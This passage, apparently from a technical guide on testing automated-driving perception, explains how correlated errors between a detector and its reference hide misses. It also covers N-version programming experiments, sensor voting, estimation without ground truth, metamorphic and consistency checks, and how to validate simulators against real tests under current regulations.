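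| 0.3 | 168 | 3.5% | 5% |
| 0.6 | 310 | 2.0% | 5% |
| 1 | 500 | 0% | 5% |

When the two miss rates are equal, the measured rate is the true rate times $(1 - \rho)$, so a correlation of 0.3 can reverse a result near the limit. If the shuttle's detector and its reference each miss 1.4% of pedestrians with that correlation, the test measures a miss rate of 0.98% and the detector passes. In the earlier example of labellers who overlooked 8 of the detector's 15 misses, the correlation was about 0.73.

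Similarly, the test misses a ghost detection when the reference labels contain the same phantom object. If both the detector and the model that drew the labels mistake a reflection in a shop window for a person, the test counts the detection as correct.

For positions, the measured differences have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{s^2 + r^2 - 2\rho sr}$, where $s$ and $r$ now stand for the standard deviations of the detector's and the reference's errors. Suppose these are 30 cm and 10 cm. If the errors are independent, the differences have a standard deviation of 32 cm, so the detector looks slightly worse than it is. If the errors have a correlation $\rho$ of 0.6, the standard deviation falls to 25 cm and the detector looks better than it is.

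### Separately written programs that failed together

Software engineers encountered this problem in N-version programming, in which several teams write a program from the same specification and a computer takes the majority output as correct. This method and Davis and Weyuker's pseudo-oracle both rely on the assumption that programs written separately will fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They pointed out that two earlier experiments had assumed both programs were right whenever their outputs agreed, so shared errors could have gone unnoticed.

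In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. The program had to decide from simulated radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more. They recorded a failure if the program crashed or if any of its 241 output values differed from those of a 28th program, the reference, which had already run on several million test cases.

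Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 tests, and eight failed together in two of those. If the failures had been independent, at least two programs would have failed together in about 127 tests, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on a software engineering blog.

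The students had made the same mistakes without copying from each other. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when numerical precision is limited. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line if the angle at the middle point is 180°, and checked only for 0°. One program with this fault failed on 231 inputs, and another failed on 37 of the same inputs. In a preliminary analysis, about half of all the faults involved two or more programs, and each shared fault appeared in programs from both universities.

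Knight and Leveson had tested one fairly small problem, and most of the programmers had less than a year's experience outside their degree courses. They cautiously concluded that N-version systems may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that the method never works. The result was still controversial, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* they accused some of the method's proponents of making inaccurate statements about their work.

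Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. The 48 programs that passed the 200 entry tests were written in three programming languages by models from several vendors. At least two programs failed on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Many agents had made the same geometrical mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

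Both experiments suggest that keeping teams apart is not enough, because some parts of a problem are hard for everyone. In perception, the hard parts include detecting people in dark clothing and people behind parked cars. The reference program had the same weakness in principle. Knight and Leveson acknowledged that a fault common to all 28 programs would have gone undetected, although they thought such a fault very unlikely.

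### Where shared errors come from

Neural networks also tend to fail on the same inputs. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) trained pairs of networks to classify small images and made the two networks in each pair increasingly different. Even when the two had separate training data, different architectures and different starting weights, their errors correlated at close to 0.60. In the night-time example, if the reference's errors correlated that strongly with the system's, a true miss rate of 5% would be measured as 2%.

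Training the networks with a penalty for failing together could bring the average correlation down to zero, but it also made the individual networks less accurate. Giving them different views of the same three-dimensional digits, to simulate different sensors, reduced the correlation more efficiently but did not remove it. The datasets were academic collections of digits, letters and simple objects, so the figure of 0.60 may not apply to pedestrians. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that a reference model is independent just because another team trained it.

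Real sensors can share errors for physical reasons. According to Berk and colleagues, redundant sensors can fail together in strong gusts of rain or when objects reflect little light or radar energy. Different sensor types should share fewer of these weaknesses, but a camera and a lidar mounted side by side will both miss a pedestrian hidden behind a van.

Each way of sharing errors needs its own check.

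| What the system and the reference share | Errors that it hides | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | People whom the sensors do not register | Record some of the same scenes with a different kind of sensor from another position, and see whether the miss rate rises |
| Training data | People of a kind that is rare or mislabelled in the data | Stage scenes with such people at known positions, and count how often both miss them |
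| Clock or calibration | Delays and angle errors that affect both positions equally | Compare both with a surveyed target and a separate clock |
| A related model that pre-filled the labels | Misses and ghosts that labellers accept from the model | Have a random half of the recordings labelled without suggestions |

The check for pre-filled labels works because testers choose at random which recordings get suggestions. In an invented case, they split recordings of 10,000 pedestrians into two equal groups. The detector misses 30 pedestrians (0.6%) according to the pre-filled labels and 70 (1.4%) according to the labels drawn from scratch. A gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance, so the suggestions are probably hiding misses. The effect may be weaker for street scenes than for other images, as it was in the relabelling study by Penquitt and colleagues.

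A shared clock is harder to notice, because the two position records can agree perfectly. Testers can add a known delay to the detector's time stamps and see how the result changes. At 10 m/s, a delay of 50 ms should move the measured position by 0.5 m. If it doesn't, the comparison software is probably using one time stamp for both records or realigning them before it calculates the error. This check shows only whether the comparison can detect a difference in timing. To find a timing error already in both records, testers need a clock that neither record uses, such as one connected to a light barrier.

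A surveyed target can reveal calibration errors that the detector and the reference share. If both use a calibration file with the wrong lidar angle, they will both place a post too far to one side, so their results will match each other but not the surveyed position. A simulator can also share the system's errors, because engineers may have tuned its simulated sensors on the system's own recordings.

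### Measuring the overlap in an audit sample

These checks help testers find a cause of shared errors, but an audit sample can measure how much the system's errors and the reference's errors overlap. The auditors need a source that neither the system nor the reference uses, and they have to search whole scenes, as in any audit for missing labels.

In an invented audit, a thermal camera and a drone locate 2,000 pedestrians at night. The detector missed 100 of them, the reference missed 100, and 34 people are in both groups. Independent errors would produce an overlap of about 2,000 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 5. Knight and Leveson used the following statistic to decide whether such an excess could be due to chance:

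$$z = \frac{K - nP}{\sqrt{nP(1-P)}}$$

Here $K$ is the number of shared failures, $n$ is the number of tests and $P$ is the probability of a shared failure under independence. For the audit, $z = (34 - 5)/2.23$, or about 13 standard deviations, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the shared failures. The correlation is about 0.31. Knight and Leveson's value of $z$ was 100.5.

Testers should do this calculation separately for day and night. In the invented test, the labels miss 0.2% of pedestrians by day and 5% at night. Suppose the detector has the same miss rates and the errors are independent within each condition. Among 100,000 pedestrians, both will miss about 25, nearly all of them at night, whereas a calculation from the overall miss rate of 0.68% would give fewer than 5. The excess arises because both do worse in the dark. It does not distort the rate measured for day or night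 separately, but pooling the data would make the reference look more dependent than it is under either condition.

Showing that the overlap is small takes far more data than finding a large one. Berk and colleagues point out that when errors are rare, the correlation is roughly the probability that one sensor fails given that the other has failed. Suppose the shuttle's testers want to show that the detector misses fewer than 1 in 20 of the people whom the reference omits. Even if it misses none of them, the testers need 73 such people for the upper end of the Wilson interval to fall below 1 in 20. If the reference omits 1% of pedestrians, the auditors would have to locate about 7,300 people to find that many. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the very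 low failure rates required of life-critical software.

### Voting among redundant sensors

If no single sensor is good enough to be a reference, testers can combine several by voting. *Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen* (Berk, Schubert and colleagues, 2018), a German overview of how to demonstrate that perception is reliable, analyses a rule that counts an object as real if at least $k$ of $n$ sensors report it. A ghost is accepted if at least $k$ sensors report it in about the same place, and a real object is lost if at least $n - k + 1$ sensors miss it. With three sensors and $k = 2$, two sensors have to be wrong for either mistake to happen. Raising $k$ to 3 removes more ghosts, but then a real object is lost if even one sensor misses it.

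If three sensors each miss 5% of pedestrians at night and two must agree, the vote misses 0.7% when errors are independent, as with the three labellers earlier. If the errors of each pair of sensors have a correlation of 0.3, the vote misses 3.4% under the beta-binomial distribution that Berk and colleagues use for dependent errors, so most of the benefit of three sensors is lost.

For very reliable sensors, even a tiny correlation between their errors matters. In their 2017 paper, Berk and colleagues considered three identical sensors that each average one safety-relevant error per 10 million hours. A correlation of 0.00001 makes the error rate of the majority vote about 7 million times as high as it would be with independent errors, though the vote is still much more reliable than any one sensor.

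The same assumption greatly affects how much testing seems necessary. To show that the vote makes no more than one error in 10 million hours, each sensor would need about 40 hours of error-free driving if errors were independent, about 5,900 hours with a correlation of 0.0001, and 19 million hours if the sensors always failed together. Berk and colleagues acknowledge that testers would then have to show that the correlation is low, which probably takes more testing.

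Voting can still help when errors are correlated. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three from their 48 programs and took a majority vote in each. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three, and the highest number fell from 10,469 to 419. But voting could not correct the mistake that many of the programs shared, and some groups failed on the same 419 inputs as their members.

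When a vote serves as the reference, the system under test should not be one of the voters. Suppose the example shuttle's detector is one of three voters and two must agree. If it misses a pedestrian whom only one of the other sensors found, the reference shows no pedestrian and the test records no miss. A vote that excludes the detector but includes another model running on the same camera images would have much the same problem.

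### Estimating error rates without a reference

Berk, Straub and their colleagues asked whether they could estimate each sensor's failure rate from the pattern of agreement between sensors. If so, ordinary cars with standard sensors could supply the data, and nobody would have to label the recordings. The 2018 overview describes the statistical model.

The model considers a limited area around the vehicle and divides time into steps. At each step, the area either contains an object or is empty, and each sensor either reports an object or does not. The true state is unknown. What the data do show is how often each combination of reports occurs, for example "camera and radar yes, lidar no". If sensor errors are independent once the true state is given, the probability of a combination $y_1, \dots, y_n$, where 1 means "yes" and 0 means "no", is

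$$P(y) = q\prod_{i} d_i^{\,y_i}(1-d_i)^{1-y_i} + (1-q)\prod_{i} f_i^{\,y_i}(1-f_i)^{1-y_i}$$

where $q$ is the probability that the area contains an object, $d_i$ is the probability that sensor $i$ detects an object that is there, and $f_i$ is the probability that it reports one that isn't. A statistical procedure then searches for the values of $q$, $d_i$ and $f_i$ that best explain the observed frequencies. The estimate of missed pedestrians from two labellers' overlapping lists is a simpler version of the same idea.

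With three sensors, the result depends on the assumption that their errors are independent, and the data cannot test that assumption. Three sensors can produce eight combinations of reports. The frequencies of these combinations add up to 100%, so any seven determine the eighth. The model also has seven unknowns: three detection probabilities, three false-alarm probabilities and $q$. It can therefore fit the data perfectly even if the sensors' errors are correlated. Five sensors supply 31 numbers for 11 unknowns, which leaves room to estimate some dependence as well.

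Ignoring the correlation between two sensors' errors again makes their miss rates look too low. Suppose neither sensor reports pedestrians who aren't there, each misses 5% of those who are, and their misses have a correlation of 0.3. Each sensor then finds 96.5% of the pedestrians the other finds, so a model that assumes independence would put both miss rates at 3.5%, just as the test against a correlated reference did.

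Berk and colleagues include extra parameters for dependence between sensors. They must choose what form the dependence takes, and the data may not show whether they chose well. When no sensor reports anything, the road may be empty, or every sensor may have missed a pedestrian. Two models that fit the reports equally well can give different estimates of how often each of these happens. Berk and colleagues expect radar, camera and lidar errors to be only weakly dependent because the sensors work on different physical principles, but they call for research to establish how dependent the errors are.

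The method has done less well as the tests have become more realistic. *Reliability Assessment of Safety-Critical Sensor Information*, by Berk, Schubert and colleagues (2019), used simulated data, where the true error rates are known. The method recovered the correct rates when the model adequately described the dependence. They named checking the model's adequacy without a reference as the main challenge.

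*Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities without Ground Truth* (2021) applied the 2019 model to real recordings from five sensors with overlapping fields of view and compared the estimates with results based on high-resolution lidar and human labels. The two sets of figures were of the same order of magnitude but did not match exactly. Agreement this close may be enough to reveal a sensor much worse than its specification, but it would not show whether the shuttle's detector misses fewer than 1 in 100 pedestrians, because estimates of 0.5% and 2% are both of the same order as 1%.

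Kryda, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth*, tried the approach on object data derived from the Waymo dataset. They added a step that converts lists of objects into the yes-or-no reports the model requires. Some of their estimates were close to the sensors' actual reliability, but the results were not robust to changes in the parameters. A tester with no reference can't tell which parameters gave the close estimates, so for now the method is better suited to deciding which sensors or conditions to audit than to replacing the audit.

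### Checks that compare the system with itself

Testers can avoid sharing errors with a reference by not using one, for example through metamorphic testing, which compares several runs of the same program. In early 2018, researchers used this method to test the lidar software in Apollo, Baidu's automated-driving system. The software uses a map to discard laser points outside the drivable area, then looks for obstacles among the remaining points. Adding a few stray points outside that area, as dust or sensor noise might, should therefore never make the software stop detecting an obstacle on the road.

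The researchers took 1,000 recorded lidar frames, added points at random positions outside the drivable area, and compared the number of obstacles the software found before and after. They did this three times, with a different number of added points each time.

| Points added to each frame | Frames in which the software found fewer obstacles |
|---|---|
| 10 | 27 of 1,000 (2.7%) |
| 100 | 121 of 1,000 (12.1%) |
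| 1,000 | 335 of 1,000 (33.5%) |

A frame normally contained more than 100,000 points, so even the largest addition was about 1% or less. Adding ten points to one frame made a pedestrian on the road disappear from the output. Baidu's team confirmed the fault after the researchers reported it, and suggested retraining the model with altered data.

Finding this fault required no labelled frames. The 33.5% is the share of frames in which one kind of artificial disturbance reduced the number of detected obstacles. It is not a miss rate, because some of the obstacles that disappeared may have been ghosts. Comparing totals also hides some changes, since the total stays the same if the software loses a pedestrian and gains a ghost in the same frame. Pedestrians the software missed in both runs don't appear in the figures. Because both runs use the same software, they are likely to share most of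 their errors.

Consistency rules work on an unaltered recording. People and cars don't vanish from one moment to the next, so a detector that reports a car in one video frame should report one nearby in the next. Anand Balakrishnan and colleagues at the University of Southern California and Arizona State University developed Timed Quality Temporal Logic, a formal language for writing such rules. A rule for the invented shuttle might require that if the detector reports a pedestrian in the middle of the image with high confidence, it also reports one within 0.5 m of that position in each of the next five frames.

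The USC Viterbi School of Engineering reported in 2019 that the team had applied its rules to two widely used detectors, SqueezeDet and YOLO, on driving videos that had no human labels. The most common faults were undetected and wrongly classified objects, and phantom objects were also common. In one case, the system mistook a cyclist seen from behind for a pedestrian because the bicycle's tyre looked like a thin vertical line.

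A broken rule doesn't always mean that the detector was wrong. A pedestrian who steps behind a parked van does disappear from view, so the rule needs an exception for hidden people, and testers have to decide how to recognise them. A detector can also satisfy every rule while being consistently wrong. If it never detects a woman in a dark coat, she can't disappear from its output. If it keeps reporting a person who isn't there beside a lamp post for a whole minute, that false detection is as persistent as a correct one would be.

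Other checks require two sensors to agree. *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues, 2024) describes a monitor that compares the object lists from a camera and a lidar while the vehicle is driving. It calculates a safety zone from the vehicle's speed and steering, and raises an alarm if the lists disagree about objects inside the zone by more than a set amount. If both sensors miss the same person, the monitor cannot detect the error because the lists don't disagree about that person. The team evaluated the monitor only qualitatively, with a model car in a laboratory.

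*Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021) notes that a monitor simpler than the main perception system can detect only some of that system's errors, and that checking for misses and ghosts requires a redundant sensor. Its benchmark for what the monitor should catch is a position error of about 1 m, which is half the width of a lane and twice the error allowed for the shuttle's detector.

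Testers can't turn the number of alarms into an error rate. In an invented example, two detectors are each tested on 1,000 pedestrians. Detector A loses 40 of them for a frame or two but detects everyone at some point. Detector B tracks 970 perfectly and never detects the other 30. A rule that raises an alarm when an object vanishes produces 40 alarms for A and none for B, although the miss rate, counted by pedestrian, is zero for A and 3% for B. The alarms help engineers find and fix A's lapses, but only a search for every pedestrian in a random sample of scenes would reveal B's misses.

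## Deciding whether a simulator may serve as the oracle

Tests with children near a moving vehicle are dangerous, heavy rain can't be scheduled, and every real-world reference needs checking. A simulator can produce thousands of scenes with children or heavy rain and list the contents of each. Whether it can serve as the oracle depends on what testers want to claim about the system.

### What a simulator stores and what it models

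Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, describe a simulation in terms that separate the world from the sensors. The state $s$ is the arrangement of the world, including where each person stands. The observation model $O(z \mid s)$ gives the probability of each possible set of sensor data $z$ when the world is in that state. A simulator's software sets the state, so it can store a pedestrian's position exactly, but it can only approximate the observation model:

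$$O_{\text{sim}}(z \mid s) \approx O_{\text{real}}(z \mid s)$$

On a test track, the detector receives real sensor data, but the reference instrument is slightly wrong. A simulator's reference has no measurement error, but its sensor data are slightly wrong, so a verdict can be correct for the simulated image and wrong for a real street.

A simulator can produce wrong test verdicts even when its coordinates are exact. It may store a pedestrian's position at the feet while the detector reports the centre of the body. The simulator's object list may include people behind walls, whom no sensor could detect, or omit parked cars that belong to the scenery, so that correctly detecting one counts as a false positive. These faults don't depend on how realistic the images are, so testers can catch them by inspecting a few scenes.

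Errors in the observation model are harder to find. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, many platforms built for speed simulate an ideal pinhole camera, which leaves out lens flare, colour fringes and the distortion caused by reading an image line by line. Simulated lidar often fails to reproduce how beams widen with distance or how different materials reflect them. Many simulators also add random noise of a fixed size, whereas real noise varies with light, temperature and surface, and is correlated over time. If a simulated dark coat reflects laser light as well as a pale one, the test loses one of its hardest cases.

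### Claims about logic, geometry and perception

Testers can readily use a simulator to check logic and geometry. For example, they can check whether the invented shuttle's software keeps track of a pedestrian for a second after a van hides her. They can also place her exactly 40 m ahead and check whether the software correctly converts her position from the camera's coordinates to the shuttle's. A wrong sign in that conversion will show up even with crude graphics. Testers can also use the simulator's object list to check the software that compares the detector's output with the reference. If they submit the list as both, the miss rate should be zero, and if they delete 1 in 100 pedestrians from the detector's copy, the rate should be 1%.

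A real-world miss rate depends on the observation model for every pedestrian, so a simulator can support a claim about that rate only after testers have compared simulated and real results.

Song, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *In the Driver's Seat*, interviewed nine people who develop or test automated driving systems at nine companies in six countries. The interviewees said that a simulator's suitability depends on its purpose, and that one good enough for testing planning or control might still be unsuitable for testing perception. A planner can work from a list of objects, which the simulator can supply exactly, but a detector works from images and laser points. Two interviewees described lighting, shadows and sensor behaviour as costly or difficult to reproduce.

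One engineer interviewed said that a model can behave differently after it is converted to run on a vehicle's smaller computer, so a simulated test of the development version may not apply to the version on the road. Better graphics cannot fix this problem. Seven of the nine interviewees came from the researchers' own contacts, and the researchers relied on interviewees' accounts without inspecting the companies' tests. The study is good evidence of how practitioners reason about simulators, but it does not measure how often simulator results are misleading.

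### False confidence and false alarms

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* distinguishes two ways a simulator can mislead testers. A simulator that is more benign than reality creates false confidence because it misses failures that would occur on the road. It can also raise false alarms by producing failures that don't occur in reality, so engineers spend time fixing faults in the simulator instead of the vehicle. The survey recommends reporting how often each kind of disagreement occurs.

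An overall agreement rate can hide the more dangerous kind. In an invented comparison, testers run 200 scenes both in a simulator and on a track:

| | Passes on the track | Fails on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Passes in the simulator | 170 | 10 |
| Fails in the simulator | 8 | 12 |

The simulator and track verdicts agreed in 182 scenes (91%), but the simulator missed 10 of the 22 failures the detector had on the track (45%).

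The survey mapped 235 studies of the reality gap. Of these, 179 (76%) try to reduce the gap and 222 (about 94%) report some procedure for validation or measurement, but only 132 compare simulation directly with reality. The survey groups metrics into four families: sensor data and perception, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics, and safety outcomes such as collisions. Only 61 studies use metrics from at least two families, and three use all four.

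A study can therefore show that its simulated rain looks realistic without showing that a detector misses the same people in it as in real rain. A slightly wrong sky colour may have no effect, but a little too much contrast between a dark coat and a wet road may let the detector find people it would otherwise miss. The survey points out that using several kinds of metric doesn't prove a link between realism and detection either. Researchers would have to show that a difference in the sensor data changes the system's behaviour and that this change alters the verdict. The survey's data don't show how many studies do this.

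The mapping covers peer-reviewed papers published in English since 2018, so it omits manufacturers' unpublished comparisons. It doesn't rank the studies by quality. A study that uses only one family of metrics may be adequate for a narrow claim about a sensor.

### A decision procedure

Testers can decide whether to rely on a simulator in six steps:

1. State the claim, including the version of the system, the conditions and the pass limit.
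2. List the physical effects on which the claim depends.
3. Check that the simulator models each effect.
4. Compare simulated and real tests at chosen points.
5. Draw the validated domain, which is the range of conditions, and the claim, for which the two were close enough.
6. Give no verdict outside that domain.

They should define "close enough" before the fourth step, for the same reason that they fix matching rules before collecting data.

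For the invented shuttle, the claim is that the current detector misses fewer than 1 in 100 adult pedestrians at 40 m by day, in dry weather, in rain and with low sun ahead. The testers list the effects and look for each one in the simulator:

| Condition | Effects on the sensor data | Modelled? |
|---|---|---|
| Dry daylight | Contrast between clothing and background; shadows; motion blur | Yes |
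| Rain | Drops that scatter laser light or sit on the lens cover; reflections from the wet road | Yes |
| Low sun | Lens flare; overexposed pixels; automatic exposure | All except lens flare |

A setting called "rain" is not enough for a "yes" in the last column, because it may only draw streaks on the image. Testers need to know what the setting changes for each sensor. In *Methodology, Procedures and Protocols for Evaluation of Applications and Virtual Test Facilities*, from a French research project, Gruyer, Régnier and colleagues check individual camera effects, including distortion and darkening towards the edges, by comparing images of the same test charts from real and simulated cameras.

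The simulator omits lens flare, which would justify stopping at the third step for low sun. The shuttle's testers include low sun in the comparison anyway, to find out how much the omission matters. They allow the simulator to understate the miss rate by at most 0.25 percentage points. They apply this limit to the upper end of the 95% interval for the gap, so that they are unlikely to accept a poor simulator because of a lucky sample. At each point, they use 100,000 simulated pedestrians and 10,000 real ones, whose labels an audit found almost complete.

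| Condition | Real miss rate | Simulated miss rate | Upper end of the gap, in points | Close enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry daylight | 0.30% | 0.28% | 0.13 | Yes |
| Rain, 4 mm per hour | 0.42% | 0.37% | 0.18 | Yes |
| Rain, 8 mm per hour | 0.61% | 0.55% | 0.22 | Yes |
| Dry, sun 10° above the horizon | 1.40% | 0.35% | 1.28 | No |

The simulator has been validated for conditions from dry daylight to rain of 8 mm per hour. Within that range, the true miss rate could be up to 0.25 percentage points higher than the simulated rate, so a simulated rate supports a pass only if it is below 0.75%.

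In rain of 6 mm per hour, the simulated miss rate is 0.46%. Adding 0.25 points to allow for the gap between simulated and real results gives 0.71%, so the detector passes. This verdict assumes that the gap changes gradually between the two tested rates, 4 and 8 mm per hour. That may be false if the shuttle's lens wiper starts automatically at 5 mm per hour. The detector could perform worst just below that rate, when the lens is wet and the wiper is still off, so the testers would need another real comparison there.

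Rain of 20 mm per hour is beyond the tested points. The simulated rate there is 0.70%, which is below 0.75%, but the verdict must be inconclusive because water may run down the lens cover in a continuous film at that intensity, and the simulator models only separate drops. Simulating a million more pedestrians wouldn't help, because the film would be missing from every scene, and a second simulator might omit it too.

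In low sun, the simulated miss rate is a quarter of the real one, so engineers can't use the simulator to judge the detector. The real recordings are enough to fail it, since it missed 140 of 10,000 pedestrians. If engineers add lens flare to the simulator, they need new recordings for the next comparison. Otherwise, they may tune the flare until the simulator reproduces the old results and learn little about how well it works on another evening.

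Even if the improved simulator passes that comparison, rain with low sun would still be outside the domain, because the testers would have validated each condition only separately. Sunlight reflected from a wet road can dazzle a camera in a way that neither test covered. The domain should therefore include only combinations of conditions that testers have compared or can justify from nearby comparisons.

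The domain also applies only to the stated claim. Close agreement on misses doesn't show that the simulator reproduces position errors to within a few centimetres, and a comparison with adults doesn't cover children. Retraining the detector can also invalidate part of the evidence. For example, the detector might have relied on a person's outline, which the simulator draws well, but after retraining rely on clothing texture, which the simulator draws poorly.

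Such a comparison requires recording 10,000 real pedestrians at each point, which is enough to establish the miss rate there without simulation. The simulator becomes useful between those points, where testers can vary the rain, clothing and walking direction without recording another 10,000 people each time. They can also use it to search for failures outside the validated domain. A simulated miss in very heavy rain is a good reason to arrange a real test, though it doesn't prove that the system would miss a real pedestrian in those conditions.

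### What regulators ask of simulation evidence

Regulators call a review of whether simulation results can be trusted a "credibility assessment". It covers the whole virtual toolchain, which is all the models and programs that produce the results. The United Nations guidelines for validating automated driving recommend comparing virtual tests with physical ones, as the 2026 survey explains. They also recommend justifying any extrapolation beyond the validation scenarios. In the shuttle example, the testers would need such a justification to give a verdict for rain of 20 mm per hour.

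EU Regulation 2022/1426, which governs the approval of automated driving systems in fully automated vehicles, contains a similar assessment of five properties of a simulation: what it can do, how accurately it reproduces the target data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what training and management its use requires, and whether it suits the assessment in question. A manufacturer can't show the last of these with a general certificate for the simulator, because suitability depends on the claim.

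Euro NCAP's virtual testing protocol shows why the exact scope of an approval matters. According to the survey, the protocol combines qualifying the simulation model with physical verification, and permits idealised perception. When perception is idealised, good results can support conclusions about how a car responds to a correctly detected pedestrian, but not about whether its sensors and software would detect the pedestrian in the rain.

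On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving systems. The Emirates news agency WAM reported in *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) that manufacturers must ensure that their virtual testing tools meet strict credibility criteria. They must also demonstrate safety through track tests and real-world trials as well as simulation.

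The forum adopted identical rules under two international agreements, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Members of the 1958 agreement recognise each other's approvals. The United States, Canada and China are not party to it and voted for the rules under a 1998 agreement that doesn't provide for mutual recognition. WAM expected the rules to take effect in about a month. François Guichard, secretary of the UN working party on automated vehicles, told AFP that he expected them to take effect in January 2027.

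An amendment pending two weeks before the vote would have required manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain, according to *ADS* (2026) from the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs. This comes close to requiring them to state the validated domain. Draft guidance on applying the rules also covers frameworks for simulation credibility, according to the same website's summary, *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*.

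The survey calls for research that turns such assessment objectives into measurable limits for specific claims. Until regulators or researchers set these limits, testers have to justify their own, like the 0.25 points in the shuttle example.

### Simulating a recorded railway line

Engineers can build a virtual world from recordings instead of designing it by hand. In *Towards Virtual Testing of Perception in the Railway Domain*, Wild, Becker and colleagues from the German Aerospace Center propose this for driverless trains on branch lines. A train usually serves a fixed line that engineers can record in advance, so the researchers suggest testing perception on a model of that line.

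First, a train with a driver records the route using sensors such as cameras, lidar and radar. Software then extracts the fixed surroundings, including their shapes and textures. The testers divide the route into situations such as stations, level crossings and open track. They then add simulated events, such as a road vehicle blocking a crossing, which a recording run is unlikely to encounter. The simulator generates sensor data for the perception system, and the testers compare the system's description of the scene with the simulator's. Finally, they combine the results into a verdict for the whole line.

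Wild and colleagues list nine requirements for such a framework. For example, the simulated sensors must agree with each other and with real maps, and the evaluation must be able to compare uncertain object lists with ground truth. They also cite a study in which differences between places, such as lane width, reduced detection performance more than a lack of visual realism did. This supports modelling the actual line, but the proposal is still a concept and its benefits need testing.

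The resulting oracle would combine two kinds of reference. The simulator stores the exact position of the added road vehicle. Software estimated the positions of recorded trees and parked cars from sensor data, so those positions are labels with the usual errors. An error in the modelled track also affects the reference for the added vehicle. If the model places the rails 20 cm too far to one side, the vehicle's distance from them is wrong by 20 cm, even though its coordinates in the simulator are exact.

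### Scenes from learned models

Learned models can make simulated sensor data more realistic. Some reconstruct a recorded street and render it from new viewpoints. Others make a conventional simulator's images look like photographs, or generate scenes from a text prompt or a sketch of where objects should be. In the survey, 41 studies generate or modify sensor data or scene content. These methods can reproduce the clutter, worn surfaces and uneven light of a real street, which would take artists a long time to model by hand.

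The gain in realism is uneven. Song and colleagues' interviewees said that 3D Gaussian splatting, which reconstructs a scene from many small, soft-edged coloured shapes, still had difficulty reproducing materials, reflections and objects that change shape. The invented shuttle test needs all three, because its scenes include dark coats, wet roads and people walking.

A reconstruction can also match its recording closely and still fail when the vehicle takes a different path. Suppose a car stayed in its lane during the recording but swerves around a parked van in the simulation. The new viewpoint shows a side of the van that no camera recorded, so the model has to fill it in. A pedestrian hidden behind the van throughout the recording will not appear in the simulation.

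Learned models also make the contents of a scene less certain:

| Scene | Source of the object list | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional simulation | Positions set by the software | Wrong reference point; scenery missing from the list |
| Reconstructed recording | Labels on the recording | Missing, phantom or misplaced labels |
| Simulated image made to look real | The original simulation | Objects that the learned model moved, erased or added |
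| Generated scene | The prompt or sketch, or labels added afterwards | Differences between the request and the result; labelling errors |

The uncertainty is greatest for generated scenes. A request for "a pedestrian 40 metres ahead" doesn't guarantee that the image contains a pedestrian, or that she appears at that distance. If the model generates only a flat image, her distance may not even have a definite value, because an adult at 40 m and a smaller person at 35 m can look the same and there is no real street to measure. Annotators can label the image, but an auditor can't check their labels against drone footage or a thermal recording of the same moment.

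In a hypothetical test, engineers use a model to generate 1,000 scenes with one pedestrian each, but the model omits the pedestrian from 20 of them. A shuttle's detector misses 12 of the 980 pedestrians who appear, a rate of 1.2%. If the engineers use their requests as the reference, they also count the 20 omitted pedestrians as misses, which raises the total to 32 of 1,000, or 3.2%.

To remove the empty scenes, they could use a second detector and discard every scene in which it finds nobody. This removes the 20 empty scenes, but also 15 in which the pedestrian is faint. The shuttle's detector missed 8 of those 15 people too, so only 4 misses remain among 965 pedestrians. The measured miss rate falls to 0.4%, and the shuttle's detector now passes because both detectors have trouble with faint pedestrians.

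Human checkers remove the need for a second detector, but they can overlook the same faint figures. Generated scenes are therefore better suited to finding possible failures than to measuring a miss rate. When the detector appears to miss someone, a person can check whether the image contains a pedestrian. If it does, testers can restage the scene on a track with a dummy at a surveyed distance of 40 m.

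## Measuring how far the simulator departs from reality

Testers can restage a simulated scene on a track to get a matched pair, with the same events in the simulator and in the real world. A single pair shows only whether the simulator was right about that scene, so testers need many pairs to estimate how large its errors usually are. Most paired tests start instead with a real scene, which testers record and rebuild in the simulator before comparing the results.

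### Recording a scene and rebuilding it

*Enhancing Radar Model Validation Methodology for Virtual Validation of Automated Driving Functions* (Elster, 2025, dissertation, TU Darmstadt) describes this procedure for simulated radar. A real radar records data while reference instruments record the vehicles' paths. Testers load those paths into the simulator, which moves virtual vehicles along them and generates synthetic radar data. In the invented shuttle test, a pair could be one real approach to a dummy 40 m ahead and a simulated copy of it.

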